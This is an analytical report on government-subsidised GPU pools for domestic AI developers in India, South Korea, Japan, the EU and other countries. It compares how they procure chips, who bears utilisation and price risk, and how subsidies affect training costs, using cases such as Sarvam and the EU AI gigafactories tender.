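# Government-subsidised GPU pools for domestic AI developers: access, market concentration and model safety

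## What public GPU pools are and why governments build them

A public GPU pool is a stock of AI chips that a government owns, rents or subsidises and opens to outside developers free or below the market price. India, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States, Canada and China all run such schemes. Most users are universities, research institutes and young companies, which use the chips to train AI models, adapt existing ones or study how they work. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the broader term "public compute" for any programme in which government money gives particular groups access to computing power. The idea comes from the supercomputers that states built for scientists, but companies with products to sell now apply for access too.

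### Chips, hours and training runs

An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images, but people often use "GPU" for rival designs too, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Usage is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, so a server with eight GPUs that runs for a day uses 192 GPU-hours.

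Pretraining is the most expensive use of those hours. It produces a foundation model, a large model with broad training that can serve many tasks. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called parameters. The developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters after every batch so that its predictions improve slightly. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller, specialised collection, such as court judgments in Tamil. It costs a fraction as much, and many developers start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Pools treat these jobs differently. South Korea's guide for applicants, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), bars the use of state GPUs for commercial services or inference.

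Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. The figures for one real run appear in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, updated in August 2026. A consortium under the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model named A.X K1 as part of South Korea's national model project. It has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for any one token, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

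6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The consortium ran between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs for about 73 days, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, which would have taken a single H200 two to three centuries.

Training uses so many chips partly to save time and partly because of memory. An H200 holds about 140 gigabytes, while A.X K1's parameters fill 519 gigabytes at one byte each, and training needs to store other working values as well. Several chips must therefore share one copy of the model. Many such groups process different parts of the data and exchange corrections after every step, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. A thousand GPUs scattered over twenty data centres can serve a thousand students well but still be close to useless for pretraining a large model.

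The number of linked GPUs that one project can get matters as much as the pool's total. The Korean guide caps a project at 256 H200s. Training A.X K1 on that many would have taken roughly ten to fourteen months, longer than the guide's support period, which runs from April to the end of December 2026. SK Telecom trained the model on GPUs it procured itself.

### The shortage

According to CNAS, 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is in the United States and China. Davies and Vipra describe a "compute divide" between a few rich technology companies and everyone else. Universities cannot do research that needs large clusters, so ambitious researchers leave for industry, and the public loses people who could have independently checked the companies' models. Start-ups may also lack the computing power to try good ideas.

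Even the American public effort is small by this standard. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's pool for researchers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that it amounted to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. About three simultaneous training runs of A.X K1's size would use all of them.

In other countries, the complaint is also about who owns the machines. Foreign companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud services that host AI work in India, according to *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* in the Financial Express, and the country imports its high-end GPUs.

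In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that had needed much less training compute than their rivals, which raised the possibility that the shortage might ease by itself. Davies and Vipra thought it too early to judge the effect on demand. Governments have not acted as if demand were falling. CNAS counted more new state-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

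### Five motives that pull apart

Davies and Vipra found that public compute programmes often pursue several aims at once: access, competition, sovereignty, science and safety research. A pool can serve one of these aims well and another badly.

India justifies its pool mainly as a way to widen access. In the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), the government says scarce computing power has confined AI development to a few large institutions, and its remedy is to offer computing power at a low price to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Such a scheme succeeds if people who had no GPUs now have some, even if it never produces a world-class model. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups want small clusters, along with software and someone to help them use it. They also said that programmes sometimes keep serving the groups that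 already knew how to apply.

Competition can mean a national industry that keeps up with foreign ones, or a market with more than a few sellers. South Korea recently had to choose how to pursue the first. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) describes a plan to invest ₩4.7 trillion of state equity in a model that can rival the leading Chinese open-source ones, including ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, said officials had weighed giving more GPUs to competing companies against pooling everything to close the gap. The companies in the existing national contest told them that reaching the frontier would require pooling. That may well be right as engineering, but it narrows access to GPUs. Japan has taken a similar approach. According to Adnkronos' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI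 Development Project* (2026), the industry ministry will give ¥387.3 billion to a robotics model project under Noetra, a company whose founders include the telecoms group SoftBank. The ministry wants Japanese companies at large to be able to use the resulting model, but the money for building it goes to a project with some very large backers.

Sovereignty here means being able to keep operating if a foreign supplier or government withdraws. The OECD reports that Japan brought cloud programmes under its economic security law and approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five GPU cloud projects, more than two thirds of it for one company, Sakura Internet. South Korea's science ministry treats GPUs as a strategic asset for "technological sovereignty", according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, GPU 4천 장 추가 지원… "산·학·연 인프라 가속화"* (2026).

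A domestic pool protects a country against losing its foreign cloud account, but it does much less to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and the alternatives are mostly American too. The 14 companies that have bid successfully to supply the IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, offer chips from makers including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). During the uncertainty over Jensen Huang's resignation and possible return as Nvidia's chief executive, the agency in charge of the Korean pool asked Nvidia whether its GPU projects would still go ahead, and Nvidia said they would, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*. These examples support CNAS's conclusion that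 national data centres shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The scientific case is older. Nagar and Eaves point out that knowledge is a public good, meaning that it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Its producers therefore capture little of its value and cannot pay market prices for chips, so the state has to pay. South Korea's new national supercomputer, Hangang, is an example. It has 8,496 GPUs, cost ₩382.5 billion and opens fully on 16 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026). Researchers used its predecessor for 1,730 projects and published 1,520 peer-reviewed papers from them, which would make it a scientific success even if no company had ever trained a model on it.

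Safety researchers need compute because they have to run, alter and sometimes train models to learn how they fail. Davies and Vipra warn that this work may not get done where it does not match commercial priorities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust among the programme's main goals. Some of the resources come from companies whose models are being studied. OpenAI, for example, pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Such contributions support people who examine models, but do not directly affect whether other users of the same pool build safe ones.

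### From supercomputers to GPU pools

Davies and Vipra trace public computing back to American defence funding, which paid for early supercomputers such as the CDC 6600 and ILLIAC IV. The Department of Energy's laboratories later used such machines to simulate nuclear weapons and the climate. European countries shared their supercomputers through the PRACE partnership from 2010 and, from 2018, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and its member states fund together. These public computing centres served academics and government agencies. They bought general-purpose processors in cycles that often lasted more than five years, which suited weather models but not the foundation models of the late 2010s, which needed many GPUs.

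To address the problem, the US Congress called for a task force on a national research resource in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. It started in June 2021 and delivered its final report in early 2023, with a phased plan covering who would run the resource, its policies and its security. NSF opened a pilot of the resource, known as NAIRR, in 2024. Davies and Vipra put its funding at $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from private contributors, including Nvidia and Microsoft, so much of the money came from companies that already had ample computing power. NSF is now moving the pilot to a permanent operations centre.

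Other governments acted at about the same time, and most aimed more directly at industry. Japan's economy ministry, METI, began paying for foundation-model developers' compute in February 2024 through its GENIAC programme. India approved its IndiaAI Mission the next month, with ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years. In late 2024 the EU added "AI Factories", hubs that combine EuroHPC supercomputers with help for start-ups. Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy that December, including up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for cloud time. South Korea spent about ₩1.46 trillion from a 2025 supplementary budget on some 13,000 GPUs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. By June 2026 the CNAS index listed 185 state-backed projects, 59 percent of them infrastructure.

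### The main schemes compared

Some of these governments own their machines, some rent from private clouds, and others hand out compute vouchers, credits that a developer spends with an approved provider. Their published figures therefore count different things, most clearly in India, where the 45,000 GPUs are chips that private cloud firms have agreed to supply at set prices. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reported that 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours had been approved by August 2026. All 45,000 chips running together would deliver that many hours in under nine days. The 237 projects share those hours, which are enough for between three and five runs of A.X K1's size.

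South Korea publishes more details than most countries. In September 2026 it had allocated 10,104 GPUs to 215 projects, with 51.8 percent in use, according to industry sources cited in Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The government plans to deploy 16,832 GPUs in 2027, a total that covers purchases from both the 2025 and 2026 budgets. This is reportedly equivalent to 23,688 of Nvidia's B200s, since some of the new chips are faster. A separate national computing centre should open at the end of 2028. Universities and institutes use the government's own GPUs for free. Small firms pay ₩800,000 a month per B200, or about ₩1,100 (80 US cents) for each hour of the month, and firms with a chief executive aged 39 or under pay half. For a smaller set of rented research GPUs, companies pay 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the market price, or nothing if they release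 their results as open source, according to Asia Business Daily's *정부, 산학연에 GPU 2000장 지원…AI 개발 역량 키운다*.

Japan has no single GPU pool. Under the METI rules for GENIAC's fourth cycle, developers find a commercial computing provider themselves and receive a grant towards the bill for about six months from late July 2026. They may not buy the capacity from universities or public research institutes. Developers can also use the state-run ABCI (2026) supercomputer, which has a frontier programme for users who reserve at least 32 nodes (linked servers) between July 2026 and March 2027.

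According to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page, Britain's pool, the AI Research Resource, consists of two university supercomputers. It has a separate application route for small and medium-sized organisations. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* describes a £36 million expansion of one of the two sites.

| Scheme | Size and date | Users | Price to the user | Source |
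|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 45,000 GPUs on offer (June 2026); 9.3 million GPU-hours sanctioned (August 2026) | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | ₹65 a GPU-hour (February 2026) | Financial Express; ANI; Press Information Bureau |
| UK AI Research Resource | Two supercomputers; sixfold growth at Cambridge due by spring 2026 | Researchers, small and medium-sized firms | Free to researchers and start-ups | UK government; University of Cambridge |
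| EuroHPC AI Factories | 15 hubs and nine new supercomputers planned (August 2025) | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Free to researchers | Nagar and Eaves |
| US NAIRR | About 5,000 H100 equivalents (August 2025); over 600 projects supported | Researchers, teachers, students, some small firms | Free; companies donate part of the capacity | Nagar and Eaves; NSF |
| Canada | C$2 billion strategy (December 2024) | Researchers and firms | Smaller firms pay part of their cloud bill | Canadian government |
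| China's city centres and vouchers | More than 30 city computing centres (August 2025) | Universities and firms | Users pay; vouchers cover part, at rates each city sets | Nagar and Eaves |
| South Korea | 10,104 GPUs allocated (September 2026); 16,832 planned for 2027 | Small firms, universities, institutes, national projects | Free to academics; ₩800,000 per B200 a month for small firms | Telecompaper; 이 |
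| Japan, GENIAC | 16 projects in the fourth cycle (2026) | Foundation-model developers | Commercial price less a grant | METI |
| California, CalCompute | No capacity; a commission to study the plan (August 2025) | Start-ups and researchers | Not set | Nagar and Eaves |

The Indian and Korean prices are both under a dollar an hour, but they cover different hardware. The Korean price of ₩1,100 is for a B200, one of Nvidia's more recent chips, while the Indian price of ₹65 is a headline figure for a mix of chips. Companies that use EuroHPC machines free of charge must commit to publishing their results.

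These figures don't show whether the money is well spent. That depends partly on who gets the GPU hours and whether they would have managed without them. It also depends on whether the pools weaken or strengthen a few firms' hold on AI development, given how much of the spending goes to the same chip and cloud companies. A further question is how safe the resulting models are, since the government paying for the training can also ask for tests.

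## How states acquire the accelerators

A government that wants to offer GPU-hours can buy chips itself or pay an organisation that has them. Either way, someone has to pay for unused hours, because an idle accelerator uses less electricity than a busy one but the chip, building and staff cost the same. The owner also loses money when a faster chip comes out, and a long contract may look expensive a year later if market prices fall. Governments differ widely in how much of this risk they take on, and India changed its approach partway through its programme.

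### Machines built with public money

Isambard-AI, one of the two machines in Britain's AI Research Resource, is a conventional public supercomputer. In September 2023 the government chose the University of Bristol to host it, and the full machine, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, opened in July 2025. Taxpayers bought the chips, so they bear the loss if researchers leave the chips idle.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states in a similar way. It specifies a machine, manufacturers compete for the contract, and the winning bid sets the price. *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) covers one such contract, for an AI supercomputer at Vienna's technical university. Manufacturers had about seven weeks, until 14 April 2026, to respond. EuroHPC JU will own the machine and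 an Austrian organisation will operate it.

The owner of such a machine can give a large part of it to one training run, because no commercial customer has a prior claim. This matters most on the biggest systems. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), written for a later and larger programme, estimates that JUPITER, in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s. JUPITER still ranked among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

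Public machines are slow to arrive and must then last for years. Isambard-AI took nearly two years from the choice of host to the full opening, and by then Nvidia was selling its next generation of chips. Even so, India, which relies on private suppliers for its pool, now also wants its own machine. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* mentions an order for a 1.1-exaflop AI system, which can perform about a billion billion calculations a second. This is presumably the system that the government plans to set up in Delhi. A minister described that system to parliament in August 2026 as a way to reduce dependence on foreign hardware, according to the Financial Express.

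Canada will fund a public AI supercomputer rather than buy one directly. The Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* will provide about C$890 million to design, build and run the machine over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27. Only a Canadian university or non-profit organisation may lead a bid, although companies can join as partners. The winner will install and run the hardware, while a separate "National Service Layer" will train and support users.

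The grant covers operation as well as construction, so the Canadian government will keep paying even if demand is lower than expected. Chip prices are more of a problem for the builder, whose roughly fixed budget will buy a smaller machine if prices rise before it places its order. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, so Canadian researchers will have to wait some time before they can use the machine.

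### Vouchers and donated hours

With compute vouchers, the state pays part of a developer's bill for using machines that others own. If a Chinese city's voucher covers 30 percent of a developer's ¥1 million computing bill, the city pays ¥300,000. Canada's fund for smaller firms' cloud bills and Japan's GENIAC grants follow the same principle.

The city owes nothing for hours that nobody books, so the provider bears the cost of idle chips. But if the provider is a computing centre that the city built, the public bears the loss. Vouchers can take effect immediately where providers have spare GPUs. They add no chips directly, and during a shortage providers may charge more and keep part of the subsidy. The developer bears most of the price risk, because a voucher of fixed value buys fewer hours when prices rise.

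The American NAIRR pilot received much of its capacity through donations. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors take part, and the programme has supported 6,000 students as well as researchers. The companies keep their machines and give researchers time on them, or credits for cloud services and AI models. Because the hardware already existed, the pilot could open about a year after the task force delivered its plan.

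Donors pay for their own idle chips, but donating an hour they could not have sold costs them little. A million dollars in credits is worth less than a million dollars in cash, because the company counts the credits at its list price, which is higher than its own cost, and the researcher can spend them only on that company's products. A permanent successor to the pilot will be difficult to sustain if it depends on companies renewing their gifts, particularly when they could sell the same hours.

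### India's lowest-bid price

India began with empanelment, which required little public money up front. The government approves private cloud firms to supply GPUs at prices set by competitive bidding, and the firms buy and own the chips. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a parliamentary answer, gives the results of the first round. The ministry invited offers on 16 August 2024. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical checks. Together they offered 18,693 GPUs, well above the target of 10,000.

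Bidders named a price for each type of GPU. On 30 January 2025 the ministry announced the lowest bid for each type, known in Indian procurement as the L1 price, and the other companies had until 14 February to match it. According to Hindustan Times' *India's AI mission portal's launch soon*, they matched it for about 14,000 of the 18,693 GPUs. In October 2026 Business Standard still gave 18,693 as the number of GPUs the government had arranged in the first round.

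Four partners of Amazon Web Services had offered 2,400 H100s but thought the lowest bid was too low to match, and supplied 1,200 of Amazon's own, less powerful chips instead. Yotta Data Services, an Indian data centre company, supplied 9,216 GPUs, about two thirds of the matched total. The ministry put the average price across all types at ₹115.85 an hour, 42 percent below the market price, and the average for the more powerful ones at ₹150. The state then offered to pay up to 40 percent of eligible users' bills.

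The matching rule is good for buyers, at least at first, because all suppliers of a given type of chip must charge the lowest bidder's price. But that bidder may have had unusually low costs, or may have accepted a thin margin to win a place in a government programme. Companies with higher costs must then drop out or hope that heavy use of their machines will make up for the low price.

India's first round provided capacity much faster than building a new supercomputer could have. By February 2025, less than six months after the call, 14,461 of the GPUs on offer were already running in the bidders' data centres, so most of the pool existed before any subsidised user arrived. The round made GPUs in India cheaper to rent, but it added far fewer of them than the headline total.

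Seven companies added 15,640 GPUs in a second round, as Aryan reported in *India likely to possess 46K graphics processing units in a fortnight* (2025). Three of the seven had also won places in the first round. An official said this was because a large language model needs a large cluster from a single supplier. After a third round, any approved company could add GPUs if it accepted the price already set.

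Officials' totals became hard to interpret. In May 2025 they expected about 46,000 GPUs to be in place by 10 June. By December the figure was a little over 38,000, of which only about 25,000 were operational, according to *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs* (Aryan, 2026). The "38,000 GPUs onboarded" were ones that companies had promised to supply, and the state owned none of them. Operational GPUs were not necessarily in use at a given moment. The GPUs also differed greatly in power (30 percent of those in the first round were low-end or older models) and were spread across many companies' data centres, so no developer could have used all of them for one training run.

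### Why the suppliers looked abroad

Under these terms the suppliers carried most of the risk. The government helped to pay for the hours that approved users booked but did not commit to buying a fixed number. An H100 rented at the L1 price of about ₹140 an hour earns ₹1.23 million a year if it is rented around the clock and half that if it is rented half the time. Either way, the supplier has to repay the loan that bought it. A low price makes this harder because the rented hours leave less profit to cover the idle ones.

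Demand can also come in large blocks. In the first round, the language-model company Sarvam received 4,000 GPUs for six months. When an allocation that large ends, thousands of GPUs become free at once, and university projects may take a long time to fill them.

By October 2026 the suppliers had asked for permission to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, which are higher than the L1 price.

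It is odd for a programme created in response to a GPU shortage to end up selling GPU time abroad. The arrangement makes commercial sense, though, because higher payments from abroad can help cover the cost of hours that Indian users don't want, and the chips stay in the country. If Indian demand recovers, suppliers will have a reason to favour foreign customers, who will pay more than Indian start-ups do at the L1 price.

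Export sales also do little for a company that has yet to buy its chips. Lenders and investors want to know who will rent them, and the prospect of unnamed foreign customers gives little assurance. The ministry therefore changed the terms for its latest round, which should bring in 10,000 new GPUs. According to Business Standard's sources, the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. One official said the guarantee would help the suppliers attract investors.

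The state has thus taken over the demand risk, and the sums are large. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years provide

10,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 438 million GPU-hours.

At the average L1 price of about ₹115 an hour, that would cost ₹50 billion, more than the IndiaAI Mission's entire computing budget of ₹45.6 billion. The official illustrated the new terms with an Intel Gaudi 2 at ₹57 an hour, which would put the total at ₹25 billion, and an AMD MI300X at ₹168 an hour, which would put it at ₹74 billion. Unless the new chips are cheap or the contract covers only part of their time, the ministry will need more money.

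The pool will also need many more users. The 9.3 million GPU-hours sanctioned by August 2026 are about 2 percent of 438 million. The sanctioned total probably leaves out the largest allocations, since Sarvam's 4,000 GPUs would provide about 17.5 million hours if they ran continuously for six months. Even with several allocations of that size, the state could end up paying for many hours that nobody uses.

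### Europe's gigafactories

The EU is also trying to get chips built by promising to buy time on them. On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", each several times the size of JUPITER when complete. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time jointly with the EuroHPC JU. The gigafactories would operate alongside the EU's 19 existing AI Factories, according to The Brussels Times.

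The terms provide for two sizes of site, each built in two phases:

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in the first phase (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment for the first phase, per site | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU payment for the expansion, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

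The EU's share is €5 billion, and member states must at least match it, which produces the advertised €10 billion of public money. But only the first phase is a firm commitment, with €1 billion from the EU and €1 billion from member states. The remaining €8 billion depends largely on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed.

Private consortia will build, own and run the gigafactories. Public authorities will buy a share of the computing time at a price agreed in advance, hoping that an "anchor customer" will make it easier to raise the rest of the money. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get its first phase running. Public payments begin only once that phase passes a technical audit, and continue for five years.

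The EU will pay at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. An equal national contribution brings the public share to 34 percent. To claim the full €1 billion of EU money for a large site, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment. Across all seven sites, the full €5 billion implies equipment spending of about €29 billion. That is close to the €30 billion in total investment that the European Commission hopes to attract, and it excludes land, buildings, electricity and staff.

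The public contribution is worth less to a builder because it is paid over time. In an earlier set of answers, the EuroHPC JU described an alternative in which governments would pay their share of the equipment up front, and proposed raising the later payments to reflect the builder's cost of capital. The final terms provide only for purchases over time and cap the EU's payments at the amounts in the table. In the first phase, a large site could receive €400 million from the EU and member states combined. If that arrives in five equal payments, one at the end of each year, and the consortium's cost of capital is 10 percent, it is worth about €303 million on the day the site opens.

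The price comes from the bids, in which each consortium must quote an hourly price for every type of chip, with separate prices for a managed platform for training models and for ready-made AI services. The EuroHPC JU will adjust the quotes for each chip's performance, so that a slow chip doesn't win just because an hour on it is cheap. It expects large discounts in return for the long commitment. After the expansion, the price for a given amount of performance may not exceed the one in the original bid.

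The consortium must find other customers for the rest of its capacity, which may include the large American cloud companies, and public users will share the schedule with these customers. If a public project needs a very large block of GPUs for one training run, the operator must provide it only "on a best-efforts basis", so the project has a weaker claim to the GPUs than the owner of a supercomputer has.

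Potential bidders have doubts about this bargain. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by the Reporter news portal, describes a fear that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The interviewees' two other complaints are exaggerated. They said that public money covers only the AI chips, but the EuroHPC JU's earlier answers also counted memory, storage, fast networking, cooling and software as eligible equipment. They also said that the terms require an equal split between training models and using them, but the 50/50 split applies only to the time that the public buys at medium-sized sites, and it divides the development platform from ready-made services. The worry about demand is harder to dismiss, especially after India's experience, because a consortium would have to fill roughly two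 thirds of a very large site with customers it doesn't yet have.

Nobody has made a bid public so far. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids did not necessarily mean the call was failing, since companies often submit complex bids in the last few days. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for medium-sized sites then moved to 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished the budget procedures needed to commit money. For technical reasons, anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again. On 25 November the deadline for large sites moved again, to 30 December, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica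 de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reported.

Several groups are still preparing to compete. The Spanish consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Portugal has reserved a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes for its own candidate site while it negotiates a possible joint bid with Spain. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group that plans to link sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, and a rival consortium, AION, that includes Orange and Iliad.

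Germany's position is less certain. TelecomTV reported that Deutsche Telekom was considering a joint bid but remained wary of the economics. The construction company Hochtief has since lost Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos as partners in its planned bid, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised by Presse Augsburg.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. Even if the current deadlines hold, the EuroHPC JU will not choose winners until 2027, and a site that takes the full 18 months could not open before the second half of 2028. India had thousands of GPUs available within six months of its first call because private companies already owned them, whereas Europe is asking companies to build most of what it wants to rent.

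### Who carries which risk

The table compares the models by who loses when chips stand idle, when they become outdated and when prices move.

| Model | Owner of the chips | Utilisation risk | Obsolescence risk | Price risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership (Isambard-AI, EuroHPC) | Public body | State | State | State, which pays in full even if chips later become cheaper |
| Grant to build (Canada) | University or non-profit group that wins the grant, most likely | Mostly the state, while the grant lasts | The builder, and the state if it wants an upgrade | The builder, which gets fewer chips if prices rise |
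| Empanelment (India, early rounds) | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | Cloud firm, if its costs rise above the fixed price |
| Advance purchase (India, October 2026) | Cloud firm | State for five years | State for five years, then the firm | State if market prices fall; the firm if its costs rise |
| Advance purchase (EU gigafactories) | Private consortium | State for the time it buys; consortium for the rest | Shared in the same way | State if market prices fall; consortium if building or running costs rise |
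| Voucher (China's cities) | Computing provider, sometimes a city | Provider | Provider | Developer, for whatever the voucher does not cover |
| Donation (NAIRR) | Donor | Donor | Donor | Researchers, whose credits buy less if prices rise |

Obsolescence may be the most expensive of these risks in the new five-year contracts. The first Indian companies signed up for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension, and the ministry let suppliers propose new chips and prices during the contract. A year after it set the first prices, officials already wanted another round of bidding for Nvidia's newer B100s and B200s. Under the five-year contracts, the state could still be paying a 2026 price in 2031.

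The European commitment could last even longer. If a consortium signs in mid-2027 and takes the full 18 months to open, public payments for its first-phase chips will run until the end of 2033. The price limit on the expansion prevents governments from paying more per unit of performance than in the original bid, but it does not automatically reduce what they pay if the market price falls by half.

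## What a subsidised GPU-hour does to the cost of training

For a developer using a public pool, the cost of a model is roughly

cost = GPU-hours × price × (1 − subsidy rate) + data + staff + failed runs.

The subsidy rate is the share of the GPU price that the state pays, so with a 40 percent subsidy, the developer pays ₹60 for a ₹100 GPU-hour. Salaries and data cost the same as before, so the same subsidy cuts a project's total cost by 30 percent if GPUs make up three quarters of its budget and by 10 percent if they make up a quarter.

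Failed runs are the hardest training cost to budget for. A training job stops when a chip or cable breaks, and one that finishes may still produce a disappointing model. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Developers save copies of the partly trained model and resume from the latest one, but they lose the work done since. They pay the subsidised price for these lost hours until their award runs out, after which they must pay the full price to continue training.

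### What an hour costs in India

A 40 percent subsidy lowers the average bid in India's first round from ₹115.85 an hour to about ₹70, close to the ₹65 that the government advertises.

The average price mixes very different chips, so it is not much use for planning a large training run. The website veda.ng lists the lowest bids for individual chip models, from a government table of May 2025. Prices near ₹65 are for entry-level chips, such as Nvidia's L4, on monthly terms. An H100 costs about twice as much.

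| GPU | Bid price per hour | After a 40 percent subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all types, first round | ₹115.85 | ₹70 |
| H100, booked for a month | ₹134.10 | ₹80 |
| H100, on demand | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| B200, on demand | ₹323 | ₹194 |

₹194 is about $2.10 at the exchange rate of late 2026, more than twice what small firms in South Korea pay for the same chip.

Suppliers' low bids reduced India's GPU prices more than the subsidy did. The 42 percent discount that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reported implies a market price of about ₹200 an hour. The bids therefore took ₹84 off the hourly price, and the subsidy took off another ₹46. The saving is probably smaller for large customers, who can usually negotiate a discount on the open market.

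### Who paid Sarvam's bill

Sarvam's six-month allocation, approved in April 2025, was the largest up to that point and consisted of 4,096 H100s. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the cost as ₹246.71 crore (₹2.47 billion) and the subsidy as ₹98.68 crore (₹987 million). Six months is about 4,380 hours, so Sarvam's award came to

4,096 × 4,380 ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours,

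at about ₹138 each. That is between the monthly and on-demand prices of an H100. The subsidy was exactly 40 percent of the bill, which left ₹1.48 billion for someone to pay.

Reports disagree about how much of the computing costs the state pays for companies building foundation models. Outlook Business relayed a Moneycontrol report in which a person familiar with the scheme said the state pays 100 percent, and that the 40 percent rate is for other work, such as inference. A year later, Raj still gave 40 percent as the limit for the selected companies in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*.

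Official documents also conflict. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹2.47 billion, which is the full cost. But the Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), published the same month, puts support for start-ups developing models at up to 25 percent of computing costs, through grants and equity.

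The finances of Soket AI, another of the selected start-ups, suggest that the state pays all or nearly all of the computing bill. According to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*, the government told parliament in February 2026 that it had approved ₹1.77 billion for Soket, including ₹1.62 billion for compute. If that were only 40 percent of the company's computing bill, Soket would have had to find another ₹2.4 billion. But its private investors contributed only about $6 million, or ₹560 million, to the funding round it announced in December.

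In return, the government expects shares in the companies. Soket's founder told Mint that the government's investment, now $21 million, will convert into shares when the company next raises money at an agreed valuation. Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt that will also convert into shares, and the Free Press Journal reported an expected stake of 1 to 2 percent. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the full bill would buy about 1.8 percent of the company, while the ₹987 million subsidy would buy about 0.7 percent. The government may convert at a discount, which would raise both figures, but the reported stake is more consistent with the government funding the full bill than with it funding only the subsidy.

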